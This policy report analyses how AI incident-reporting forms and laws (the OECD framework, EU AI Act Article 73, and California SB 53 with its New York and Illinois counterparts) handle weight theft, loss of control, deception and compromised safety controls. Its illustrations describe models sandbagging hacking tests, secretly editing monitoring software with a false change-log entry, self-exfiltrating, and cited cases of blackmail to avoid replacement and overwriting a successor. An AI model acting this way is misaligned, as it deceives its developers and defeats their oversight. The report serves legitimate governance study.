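# Reporting AI incidents before anyone is hurt: stolen model weights, loss of control, deceptive models and bypassed safety controls

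## Incident forms, reporting triggers and four kinds of event

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority or database when something goes wrong with an AI system. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had similar schemes, and recent laws in Europe and the United States extend the idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most forms follow the pattern of an accident report, covering what happened, how bad it was and who was harmed. That pattern is a poor fit for some of the events that most concern lawmakers. Thieves can steal a model, or a model can mislead its own developer, long before anyone is harmed, and perhaps no one ever will be.

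### An invented theft

Suppose a company's security team checks its network records and finds that a machine in the data centre sent about a terabyte of files to an unknown address over the weekend. The files are the weights of the company's newest model, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters and monitoring. As far as anyone can tell, nobody has used the stolen copy yet, and nobody is hurt.

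The company decides to report the theft using a form that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed for use across borders and industries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information for the form, seven of them mandatory. The company can easily fill in the title, the description, the supporting material and the details of the person reporting. It can also easily select a severity, since the choices include "hazard" and "serious hazard".

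The first problem is that the form requires a type of harm. The choices include physical and psychological harm, economic or property damage, violations of rights and "other", but not "none". The form also requires an account of how the AI system relates to the incident, with choices such as direct cause, contributing factor and human error, although in this case the model was stolen and did nothing itself. The optional boxes for deaths, injuries and effects on human rights stay empty. There is no box for how much of the model the thieves got or whether they can run it, so the facts a regulator would most want have to go into the free-text description.

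A company whose model was stolen could tick economic or property damage on an incident form. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts financial losses and violations of industrial property rights as harm to property. But that entry would record the company's own loss, while the public concern is what the thieves might do to other people with the model. Theft also doesn't fit easily under the OECD definition of an incident, which requires the harm to result from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

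Other forms raise the same difficulty. Annotators for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, record whether they can link the technology's behaviour directly to a harm and whether an identifiable entity experienced that harm. For the invented theft, they would answer no to the first question, and no to the second unless the company counts as a victim. A form is harm-based if its main fields describe the harm done, its severity and who suffered it.

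### The trigger and the fields

The reporting trigger, the legal condition that makes an event reportable, determines whether the company must report the theft. The fields, the items of information that the report contains, determine whether the form can describe it. Some existing schemes have suitable triggers but inadequate fields, and others have the reverse problem.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company in the example therefore has no duty to report, although it could have written the report in ten minutes.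 A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the event involved the developer's own use of the model. None of these items is a description of harm, though the reasons would have to mention the death or injury that made the exfiltration reportable.

New York has the same injury condition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires the same four items of content, in New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that borrows heavily from both, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

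In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that provide general-purpose AI (GPAI), requires signatories to report cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of model weights, within five days. This requirement does not mention injury. The problem is that the report must describe the resulting harm and the victim, and there may not yet be either.

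Under the new state laws, theft of frontier weights and loss of control over a frontier model are reportable only if they meet the injury condition. Only the category for deceptive models applies without harm, and it has other limits. People often assume that any such theft or loss of control is reportable, which is understandable because earlier drafts were broader. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the 2025 bill, under which a theft or escape of weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

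The wording of a reporting trigger can determine which incidents authorities learn about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research by Kesari on American data-breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had taken the encryption key too. In states that began requiring reports of such thefts, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

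### Four kinds of event

Weight theft, or weight exfiltration, is the unauthorised transfer of model weights out of secure storage. For example, an engineer might copy the weights to a personal drive before leaving for a competitor. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses the term "(self-)exfiltration" to include a model that transfers its own weights, and its definition also covers unauthorised access.

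Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, a model assigned to test one company's software starts probing other companies' servers, and the engineers need two days to find and end all the processes it started. A model that oversteps its instructions but stops at the first command is misbehaving, which is less serious. The state laws use the term without defining it. The European code describes the corresponding risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

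Deception here means behaviour by which a model evades its developer's oversight. For example, a model might recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately do badly so that the developer releases it with fewer restrictions. The European code's definition includes almost exactly this example. The state laws exclude deceptive behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it, and cover other deceptive behaviour only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk (roughly, the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage).

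The remaining kind of event is the compromise of safety controls, the technical and organisational measures that restrict, monitor or contain a model. An intruder who switches off the filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens has compromised a safety control, even if nobody sends such a request before the change is noticed. New York's 2025 bill had a category for the critical failure of controls. The enacted state laws have no such category, although deception that subverts the developer's controls comes close. The European code covers circumvention of safeguards as part of an incident's root-cause analysis.

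One event can belong to several of these kinds. A model in internal use might disable the logging of its own actions, tell the engineers that the logs are complete, copy its weights to an outside server and keep running there, where nobody at the company can shut it down. That would be a compromised control, a deception, a weight theft and a loss of control. The label can determine whether the law requires a report. If nobody was hurt, a developer in California would not have to report the event as a theft or a loss of control, but would have to report it as deception if it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk, as the act requires.

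The overlap also doesn't fit the way institutions divide the work. Wei and Heim explain that safety measures protect outsiders from an AI system, while security measures protect the system from outsiders. They note that industries have tended to run separate reporting schemes for the two, under different regulators, even though the two kinds of incident often occur together. A cybersecurity agency would be a natural place to report a theft by a hacker. But a theft by the model itself is both a security breach and a safety failure, and a form that allows only one category would record only one of them.

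### Realised harm, potential harm, hazards and near misses

Perset and Aranda base the OECD's vocabulary on the difference between realised and potential harm. An AI incident involves realised harm, which is injury, damage or a violation of rights that has already happened. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A hazard is "serious" if it could lead to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or something comparably severe.

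A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, which simplifies filing but obscures whether the danger has passed. If the security team had cut the connection after the first few files, the danger would have passed and the invented theft would have been a near miss. Instead, the stolen copy still exists, so the theft is a hazard that could still lead to harm. An authority would want to study a near miss but act on a hazard that is still ongoing.

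Sources define "incident" and "hazard" differently. Wei and Heim use "incident" for near misses as well as for events that cause harm, and "hazard" only for a flaw or condition in the system itself, such as a weakness that nobody has yet run into. A theft of model weights could therefore be a hazard in an OECD filing, while under Wei and Heim's scheme the question would be whether the theft was already an event that could have caused harm. From here on, "hazard" has the OECD meaning.

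### Why governments want early reports, and why forms start from harm

The main reason to require reports before anyone is hurt is to give authorities time to act. According to the legislative findings in AGORA's copy of the California act, timely reports are essential for public authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and to respond when dangerous capabilities appear in frontier models. The New York State Legislature adopted nearly the same finding. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued in AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that governments need such reports to intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. In the days after a theft of weights, an authority could warn likely targets of an attack or help trace the copy. Requiring an injury before a theft is reportable conflicts with this reasoning,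 because much of that opportunity has gone by the time someone is hurt.

Early reports also provide information that only the company has. According to Perset and colleagues, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in the news media. A theft from a data centre reaches the news only if somebody discloses it, and the public knows even less about models that developers have not released. Companies may not volunteer this information. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, and that competition may discourage voluntary reports.

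Incidents that cause no harm are also worth reporting because they may far outnumber the harmful ones. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. At those rates, an authority that collected only harmful incidents would miss most of the evidence. Wei and Heim note that nobody knows whether AI has similar proportions. The argument probably suits everyday errors better than thefts of frontier weights, which are likely to be rare. The reason to report those thefts is the warning they give.

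Forms start from harm for equally practical reasons, beginning with the fact that harm leaves evidence. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines tangible harm as "observable, verifiable, and definitive", and offers a common framework so that different monitoring efforts can compare their results. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* also scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm. Records of this kind also show how harm comes about in practice, and CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses several hundred real cases for this purpose. The invented theft would be hard to score on a scale like the tracker's, because the score would depend on who has the copy and what they intend.

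A harm threshold also limits the number of reports and leaves less to argue about. In the safety-critical industries that Wei and Heim examined, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near misses mostly go to voluntary schemes. A threshold set too low can overwhelm an agency with reports of little use, while a vague one lets companies dispute what they must report. When American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the disputed fault. An AI developer would have similar room to argue about a duty to report whatever "could plausibly" lead to harm, and much less if the rule specified the event itself, as the European code does with exfiltration.

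## The OECD reporting framework and older product-safety forms

The OECD form from the invented theft is a good example of a harm-based form, and other authorities may well copy it. Perset and colleagues designed it so that countries could collect comparable reports from the start, since aligning separate national schemes later would be costly. The European Commission says in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that EU reporting on AI incidents should follow the OECD framework wherever possible. A gap in the OECD form could therefore reappear in other forms.

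The framework draws on four existing resources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and an OECD portal that lists product recalls. Perset and colleagues found 88 possible fields in them. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 that supplied missing information. Two of the four resources collect AI failures and a third collects faulty products, so this method favoured facts that people already recorded about visible problems and was unlikely to produce a field for stolen model weights.

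### The 29 fields

The OECD calls the fields "criteria" and sorts them into eight groups.

| Group | Fields | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; relation of the AI system to the incident; submitter; date; country; supporting material; name and version of the system; developer or deployer | Title, description, relation, submitter, supporting material |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; harm type; quantification of harm; unintended or wrongful use | Severity, harm type |
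| People and planet (3) | Affected stakeholders; effects on human rights; related OECD principles | None |
| Economic context (4) | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and input (1) | Link to the training data | None |
| AI model (3) | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems | None |
| Task and output (2) | Task; level of autonomy | None |
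| Other (3) | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; additional information | None |

The date, the country, the name of the system and the name of its developer are all optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, because someone whose loan application failed may not know whose software made the decision. But a developer reporting on its own model knows all of these things, so there is less reason to make them optional. Perset and colleagues allow an authority to make more fields mandatory, and say it may want extra guidelines for people with privileged access to information about causes and impacts.

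For harm type, the reporter can choose physical, psychological, reputational or environmental harm, "economic/property" harm, harm to "public interest/critical infrastructure", harm to "human or fundamental rights", or "other", which the reporter must specify. The severity options are "Hazard; serious hazard; incident; serious incident; disaster; other (specify)". The optional field for affected stakeholders lists "Consumer; children; workers; trade unions; business; government; civil society; general public; other (specify)". A separate field, which applies only where the harm can be quantified, covers deaths, injuries, economic losses, compensation and the number of people affected.

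The mandatory field on how the AI system relates to the incident is hard to fill in when the system is attacked or the model is deceptive. Perset and colleagues illustrate each choice with an example: a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes, a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions, and a physician accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggested. In each example, the harm comes from what the system does or from how people build and use it, and none involves an attack on the system itself. The nearest choice for a deceptive model is "direct cause", which the OECD explains as a malfunction or an erroneous output, but a model that deliberately fails a test has arguably neither malfunctioned nor produced an erroneous output.

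### Hazards in the OECD framework

The framework accepts reports of hazards, as its severity choices show. The AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD plans to open to submissions, already has a heading for future threats. The definition of a hazard is also broad. Perset and Aranda explain that a hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context and can arise at any stage of the system's life, so a hazard report can cover an unreleased model.

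Perset and Aranda also count misuse, including intentional misuse, as "use" of an AI system. In the hypothetical theft, whatever the thieves later do with their copy of the weights would be a use, and it could plausibly lead to harm. Stolen weights therefore fit the OECD definition of a hazard better than its definition of an incident.

The severity field has a weakness because it combines whether harm has happened with how bad it is. Realised harm has three levels (incident, serious incident and disaster), but potential harm has only two, one of which, "serious hazard", covers everything from an event that could kill one person to an event that could overwhelm a society. The theft of a model that might help a burglar defeat an alarm and injure someone badly would get the same value as the theft of one that might help someone cause a pandemic.

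The harm type field doesn't distinguish between realised and potential harm. The OECD's article about the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, describes this field as "the type of harm caused". For a hazard, this can only sensibly mean the type of harm that could follow, but the framework doesn't specify this, and two companies reporting identical thefts of model weights could easily fill in the field differently.

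Some other proposals are even more closely tied to harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, proposed a form with 30 fields, eight of them for separate kinds of harm. Their severity scale runs from low to critical, and even the lowest level describes a minor service interruption that has already occurred. They list unauthorised access as a type of incident, so a weight theft could be recorded under that type. But they object to databases that record events that did not result from an AI application, such as smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Someone could make the same objection to recording a weight theft.

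### High-risk AI systems under Article 73

The EU AI Act has its own reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or control parts of critical infrastructure. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company that provides such a system must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, or two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

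The trigger requires realised harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, gives the definition. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
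- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An event that could lead to one of these outcomes, but has not, is not reportable under Article 73.

The article's two-day deadline also applies to a "widespread infringement", which the act defines to include conduct that is "likely to harm" people's collective interests in several countries. On the European Commission's reading, the infringement must also be a serious incident, so the phrase shortens the deadline for some incidents but doesn't expand what must be reported.

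A company with stolen weights could instead argue that the theft is serious harm to property. The draft guidance makes this difficult because it treats damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Copying a file leaves the original usable. This test was clearly written with physical damage in mind, but the guidance also lists other factors, including economic impact, so the point is open to dispute.

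The theft might not be reportable under Article 73 even if the thieves later hurt someone. The draft guidance limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A company could argue that a criminal running a stolen copy with its safeguards removed is doing neither, though an authority could reply that criminal misuse of a powerful model is foreseeable.

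The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, so Article 73 doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during pre-release testing. It is less clear whether internal use is exempt, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU.

Article 73 also covers only AI systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which the code of practice describes. Both duties can apply when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, since amendments in July 2026, the company generally reports incidents with such a system to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, instead of to a national authority.

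It is unclear how much Article 73 covers at present. When the European Commission published its draft guidance, it expected the article to apply from August 2026, according to its notice *AI Act* (2025). The July amendments then postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't directly cover it. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and until they apply, there may be few systems for Article 73 to cover.

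The draft form that accompanies the article has room for more kinds of incident than the trigger covers. In the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the main harm field is a set of boxes for classifying the incident as death, harm to health, one of two kinds of infrastructure disruption, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, harm to property, harm to the environment, or "All other reportable incidents". The narrative field is for what went wrong and what the effects were, both marked "if applicable". The form has a field for the estimated number of users affected, but none for a victim's name or injuries. If the law gave a developer a reason to submit this form, the developer could describe a weight theft on it reasonably well.

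Some of the other fields seem out of place for software, such as the serial number, the batch number and the "manufacturer awareness date". Article 73 puts the reporting duty on providers and doesn't mention manufacturers. These fields appear to have been carried over from a medical-device form.

### Potential harm in medical-device rules

The AI Act also follows EU medical-device law in other ways. The draft guidance takes most of its examples of serious harm to health from device guidance, and the deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days match those for devices. But the act's definition of a serious incident, unlike the one for devices, doesn't include potential harm. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the main EU law on medical devices, defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a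 serious threat to public health. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act also included the words "might have led or might lead", but lawmakers removed them before adopting the act.

Product-safety reporting does not always require harm. Medical device manufacturers in the EU have to report near misses if the possible outcome was serious enough. For AI systems that are medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, and injuries and near misses are reported under the device rules. A near miss with an AI diagnostic tool can therefore be reportable under those rules, while a near miss with an AI system that controls a lift is not reportable under Article 73.

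Article 88 of the device regulation also covers incidents that are not serious enough to report individually. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of these incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks and has led or "may lead to risks" to health or safety.

US medical device rules also require reports of some failures that haven't hurt anyone. According to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the online edition of the US federal regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer must report within 30 days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction if a recurrence in that device or a similar one would be "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury". For example, if a nurse notices that an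 infusion pump is running too fast and stops it before it harms the patient, the manufacturer would probably still have to report, because the same fault might harm the next patient. The FDA's guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), includes a question about this kind of intervention.

The American report still has many fields about harm. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the patient's name or other identifier, age, gender and weight, and the outcome of the event, such as death or serious injury. But manufacturers need to supply only what they know or could reasonably find out, and the event type field includes "malfunction" as well as death and serious injury. The report therefore has a category for events that hurt nobody, which the OECD's harm type field lacks.

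### Consumer products and automated vehicles

Companies must also report some consumer product hazards before anyone is injured. Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The same applies to information that a product has a defect which could create a "substantial product hazard", meaning a substantial risk of injury to the public. They must also report breaches of certain safety rules and standards. The duty can therefore apply to a toymaker that discovers a small magnet can come loose, even if no child has swallowed one.

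The full report to the commission must describe the nature and extent of the injury "or risk of injury", so the same field works whether or not anyone has been hurt. The OECD already had a similar model in its recall portal. Perset and colleagues list a description of the hazard and the "possible injuries" among the portal's fields. None of the 29 fields in the OECD's reporting framework is specifically for possible harm.

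The American rules for automated vehicles differ in requiring a physical impact. Under a standing order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first issued in 2021, companies report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. A crash means a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death, so companies don't have to report under this order when a car drives itself through a red light without hitting anything. A 2025 amendment exempted the most minor property damage. The harm fields cover property damage and the highest alleged severity of injury, and "no injuries reported" is a valid answer.

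The order requires a company to report a qualifying crash whoever was at fault, so the company can't avoid reporting by arguing that its software worked correctly. That rule would suit AI incidents. In the EU, by contrast, Article 73 doesn't cover AI in motor vehicles, because vehicles have their own safety legislation. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, although the Commission's draft guidance had listed it among the products Article 73 covers.

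### Products, malfunctions and people at risk

These older schemes show that regulators can require reports about potential harm and that companies can complete them. But the schemes all assume an identifiable product and somebody it could injure, and most also assume that the product has malfunctioned or has some other fault. These assumptions hold for pumps and toys, but less well for the four kinds of event that concern legislators in frontier AI.

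All three assumptions fail for weight theft. A serial number helps a manufacturer find and recall a faulty device, but a thief can modify and rename a stolen model, and the company can't recall a copy it can't find. The stolen model also works as intended, and the failure was in the company's security. The company can't say who might be injured either, since that depends on what the thief does next. The American test for device malfunctions doesn't help much, because it concerns what would happen if the event occurred again, and the first theft is already dangerous.

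Loss of control is closer to a product failure. The draft guidance on Article 73 gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and a model that ignores an instruction to stop would surely qualify. It is harder to say whether a model has malfunctioned when it oversteps its limits by pursuing its assigned task too well, like the model that was assigned to test one company's software and started probing other companies' servers. The owners of those servers are identifiable, but they would mostly suffer financial loss or disruption, and device reporting is about injuries to people. Device rules also assume that the product is on the market. American manufacturers report on devices that they "market", and the EU definition of a device incident covers devices available on the market, so an equivalent rule for AI would miss a model in internal use.

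The malfunction assumption causes the most trouble with deception. The draft guidance describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of its hacking ability and the developer records the low score in that documentation, the model performs as well as stated or better. The developer may not have put the model on the market, and no particular person is in danger. The immediate harm is that the developer is wrong about what its own model can do. Something like the EU's trend reports might suit minor deceptions that mean little individually, but the developer would first have to detect and count them.

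Compromised safety controls come closest to fitting the older schemes. A filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens belongs to an identifiable model. If a software error stops the filter from working, that is an ordinary malfunction. The filter also resembles what the AI Act calls a "safety component", a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, although the act uses that term to help decide which systems are high-risk. If an intruder switches the filter off, the same protection is lost, but the cause is sabotage.

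The remaining difficulty is knowing who is at risk and how likely they are to be hurt. The manufacturer of a faulty infusion pump knows that the fault endangers the patient connected to it, and can estimate how often it would injure someone. A missing pathogen filter endangers nobody until a malicious user notices the gap, when it could endanger thousands, and the developer has little basis for estimating how likely that is. If the law required a report only when serious injury was "likely", as the American device rule does, many developers could honestly conclude that they had nothing to report.

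## The critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois law

Legislators wrote the newest American reporting laws specifically for frontier models, so the laws don't depend on a faulty product or a patient connected to it. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in nearly identical words that mention stolen weights, loss of control and deception. But developers have to report most of these events only after someone has been hurt, so the requirement is narrower than the American rule for a malfunctioning infusion pump.

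### The four categories in California's SB 53

California's act is the model for the other two. In AGORA's copy, any of the following is a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
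- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, under several further conditions

Only the deception category can apply before any harm has happened. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* describes the other three as requiring injury or death, which is slightly too strong because harm from a catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property damage.

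Even a minor injury, such as one broken wrist, is enough to make a weight theft or a loss of control reportable. Financial damage doesn't count in either category. If criminals used a stolen model to take $900 million from banks without hurting anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it.

The weights category also covers modification. An intruder who alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests has compromised a safety control. This is the closest the category comes to covering such compromises, and it too becomes reportable only after an injury.

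The condition is also hard to apply because a developer can't see what thieves do with their copy. To know that it has a duty to report, the developer would have to learn that somebody was hurt, that an AI model contributed, and that the model was the one stolen from it. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the period never starts if nobody traces the injury to the theft.

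A developer is better placed to notice a loss of control, at least while the model runs on the developer's own computers. But the act doesn't define "loss of control". The closest it comes is a phrase elsewhere about a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". California has already had to apply the act's definition of a critical safety incident to an intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

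### Catastrophic risk

The deception category and the category for large-scale harm both depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses of over $1 billion, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

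- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining a model with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares also doesn't count as property damage, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a September hearing.

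Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, badly guarded weights can pose such a risk while they are still on the developer's servers. Large developers must publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights. But the theft of those weights is not itself a critical safety incident, even though it may be the clearest sign that the risk was real.

The requirement about what the model does can exclude very large losses. Suppose thieves direct a stolen model step by step through a $2 billion fraud. The model isn't helping with a weapon or acting without human oversight, and it isn't evading its users' control, because the thieves are now its users. If nobody is injured, the developer could plausibly conclude that none of the four categories applies.

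### The elements of the deception category

The deception category has five elements, all of which must be present. To illustrate them, suppose a developer uses its newest model to maintain the company's own software. A monitoring program keeps pausing the model's work, so the model edits the program to ignore certain commands and records the edit in the change log as a routine clean-up.

The model must use deceptive techniques, which the act doesn't define. The false entry in the change log looks like one. An edit that the model described accurately would be disobedient but probably not deceptive.

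The model must use deceptive techniques against the frontier developer. Internal use easily meets this condition. If a hospital licensed the same model and the model disabled the hospital's own monitoring, the category wouldn't apply, because the model would have deceived the hospital, not the developer.

The model must also use the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that invents a citation in a report for its developer misleads the developer but doesn't subvert the controls. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of its hacking ability is a harder case. The test results help determine which restrictions the developer applies, so the test is arguably a form of monitoring, but a developer could dispute that. The word "to" also implies a purpose, and people disagree about whether and how anyone can establish a model's purpose.

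The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, the companies that search hardest for deception would have the most to report. The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, so a model that falsifies its results during a chemistry test could still qualify.

The exclusion does remove much of the existing evidence, however. The Assembly committee's September analysis gives four examples of models that evaded human oversight or cheated:

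- GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots.
- A model that was due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was supposed to go.
- Models that were losing at chess hacked the opposing program.
- A Claude model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement.

Probably none of these would have been reportable. All four happened in research settings, and in the GPT-4 and chess cases the target wasn't the developer.

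Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the example of the edited monitoring program, one engineer might argue that a model that secretly weakens its own monitoring is already evading its developer's control, one of the act's three routes to catastrophe. A colleague might reply that the model edited the program only to finish its task and has shown no sign that it could contribute to 50 deaths. The act doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with, and the developer makes the first judgement. The word "demonstrates" also suggests that a suspicion isn't enough. This category doesn't require harm, but it gives a company a lot of room to decide that it has nothing to report.

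### The September 2025 amendments

Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covers the 8 July text and amendments that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to make.

| Event | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Reportable without any harm | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
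| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Reportable, with the casualty threshold lowered to more than 50 |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Reportable without any further condition | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

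The hypothetical theft from the start of this report would have been reportable under the July text. Loss of control was already reportable only if it caused harm, and the later change removed property damage from the harms that counted. The July amendments would also have added a fifth category, for a model that reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk for the first time. The enacted text omits this category, which would have notified the state of a danger before any incident.

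The narrower version appeared very late. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, the committee approved it on 11 September, and both houses had passed it by 13 September. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. In its analysis, the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

The analysis was not fully updated to reflect the change. In both July and September, it said the reporting system would identify potential harms and mitigate them before they escalated into catastrophes. It also said a developer would have to notify law enforcement immediately if, for example, it discovered that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted definition, that discovery is a critical safety incident only if the weapon has already caused harm or the model also deceived its developer in the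 required way.

### Reasons for the narrowing

The committee says the bill changed "to address opposition concerns". Its September list of concessions includes the injury condition, the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list gives no reason for making a stolen model reportable only after an injury.

Nobody involved appears to have given a fuller public explanation. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that when its reporters asked Wiener's staff about the reasons for the late amendments, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. It also reports that the AI company Anthropic provided technical assistance and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, one of the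 bill's sponsors, said the governor's office had also helped shape the final amendments.

In a July letter, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to "highly abstract risks" such as a model evading human control. It argued that companies could face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that the bill's definitions were vague and contradictory. In September they added that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could steal sensitive information from the state.

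These arguments apply better to some categories of incident than to others. Companies had reason to want a clearer test for deception, because whether a model has deceived its developer is often debatable. But the amendment made the test depend on catastrophic risk, a term the industry had criticised as vague. The exfiltration of weights is already a fairly definite event, and adding an injury condition makes it harder to tell whether the duty to report applies. The concern about confidentiality is stronger, because a report about a theft could show other attackers how the developer's security failed. The state could address that by protecting the reports, which it needs to do anyway for those it receives.

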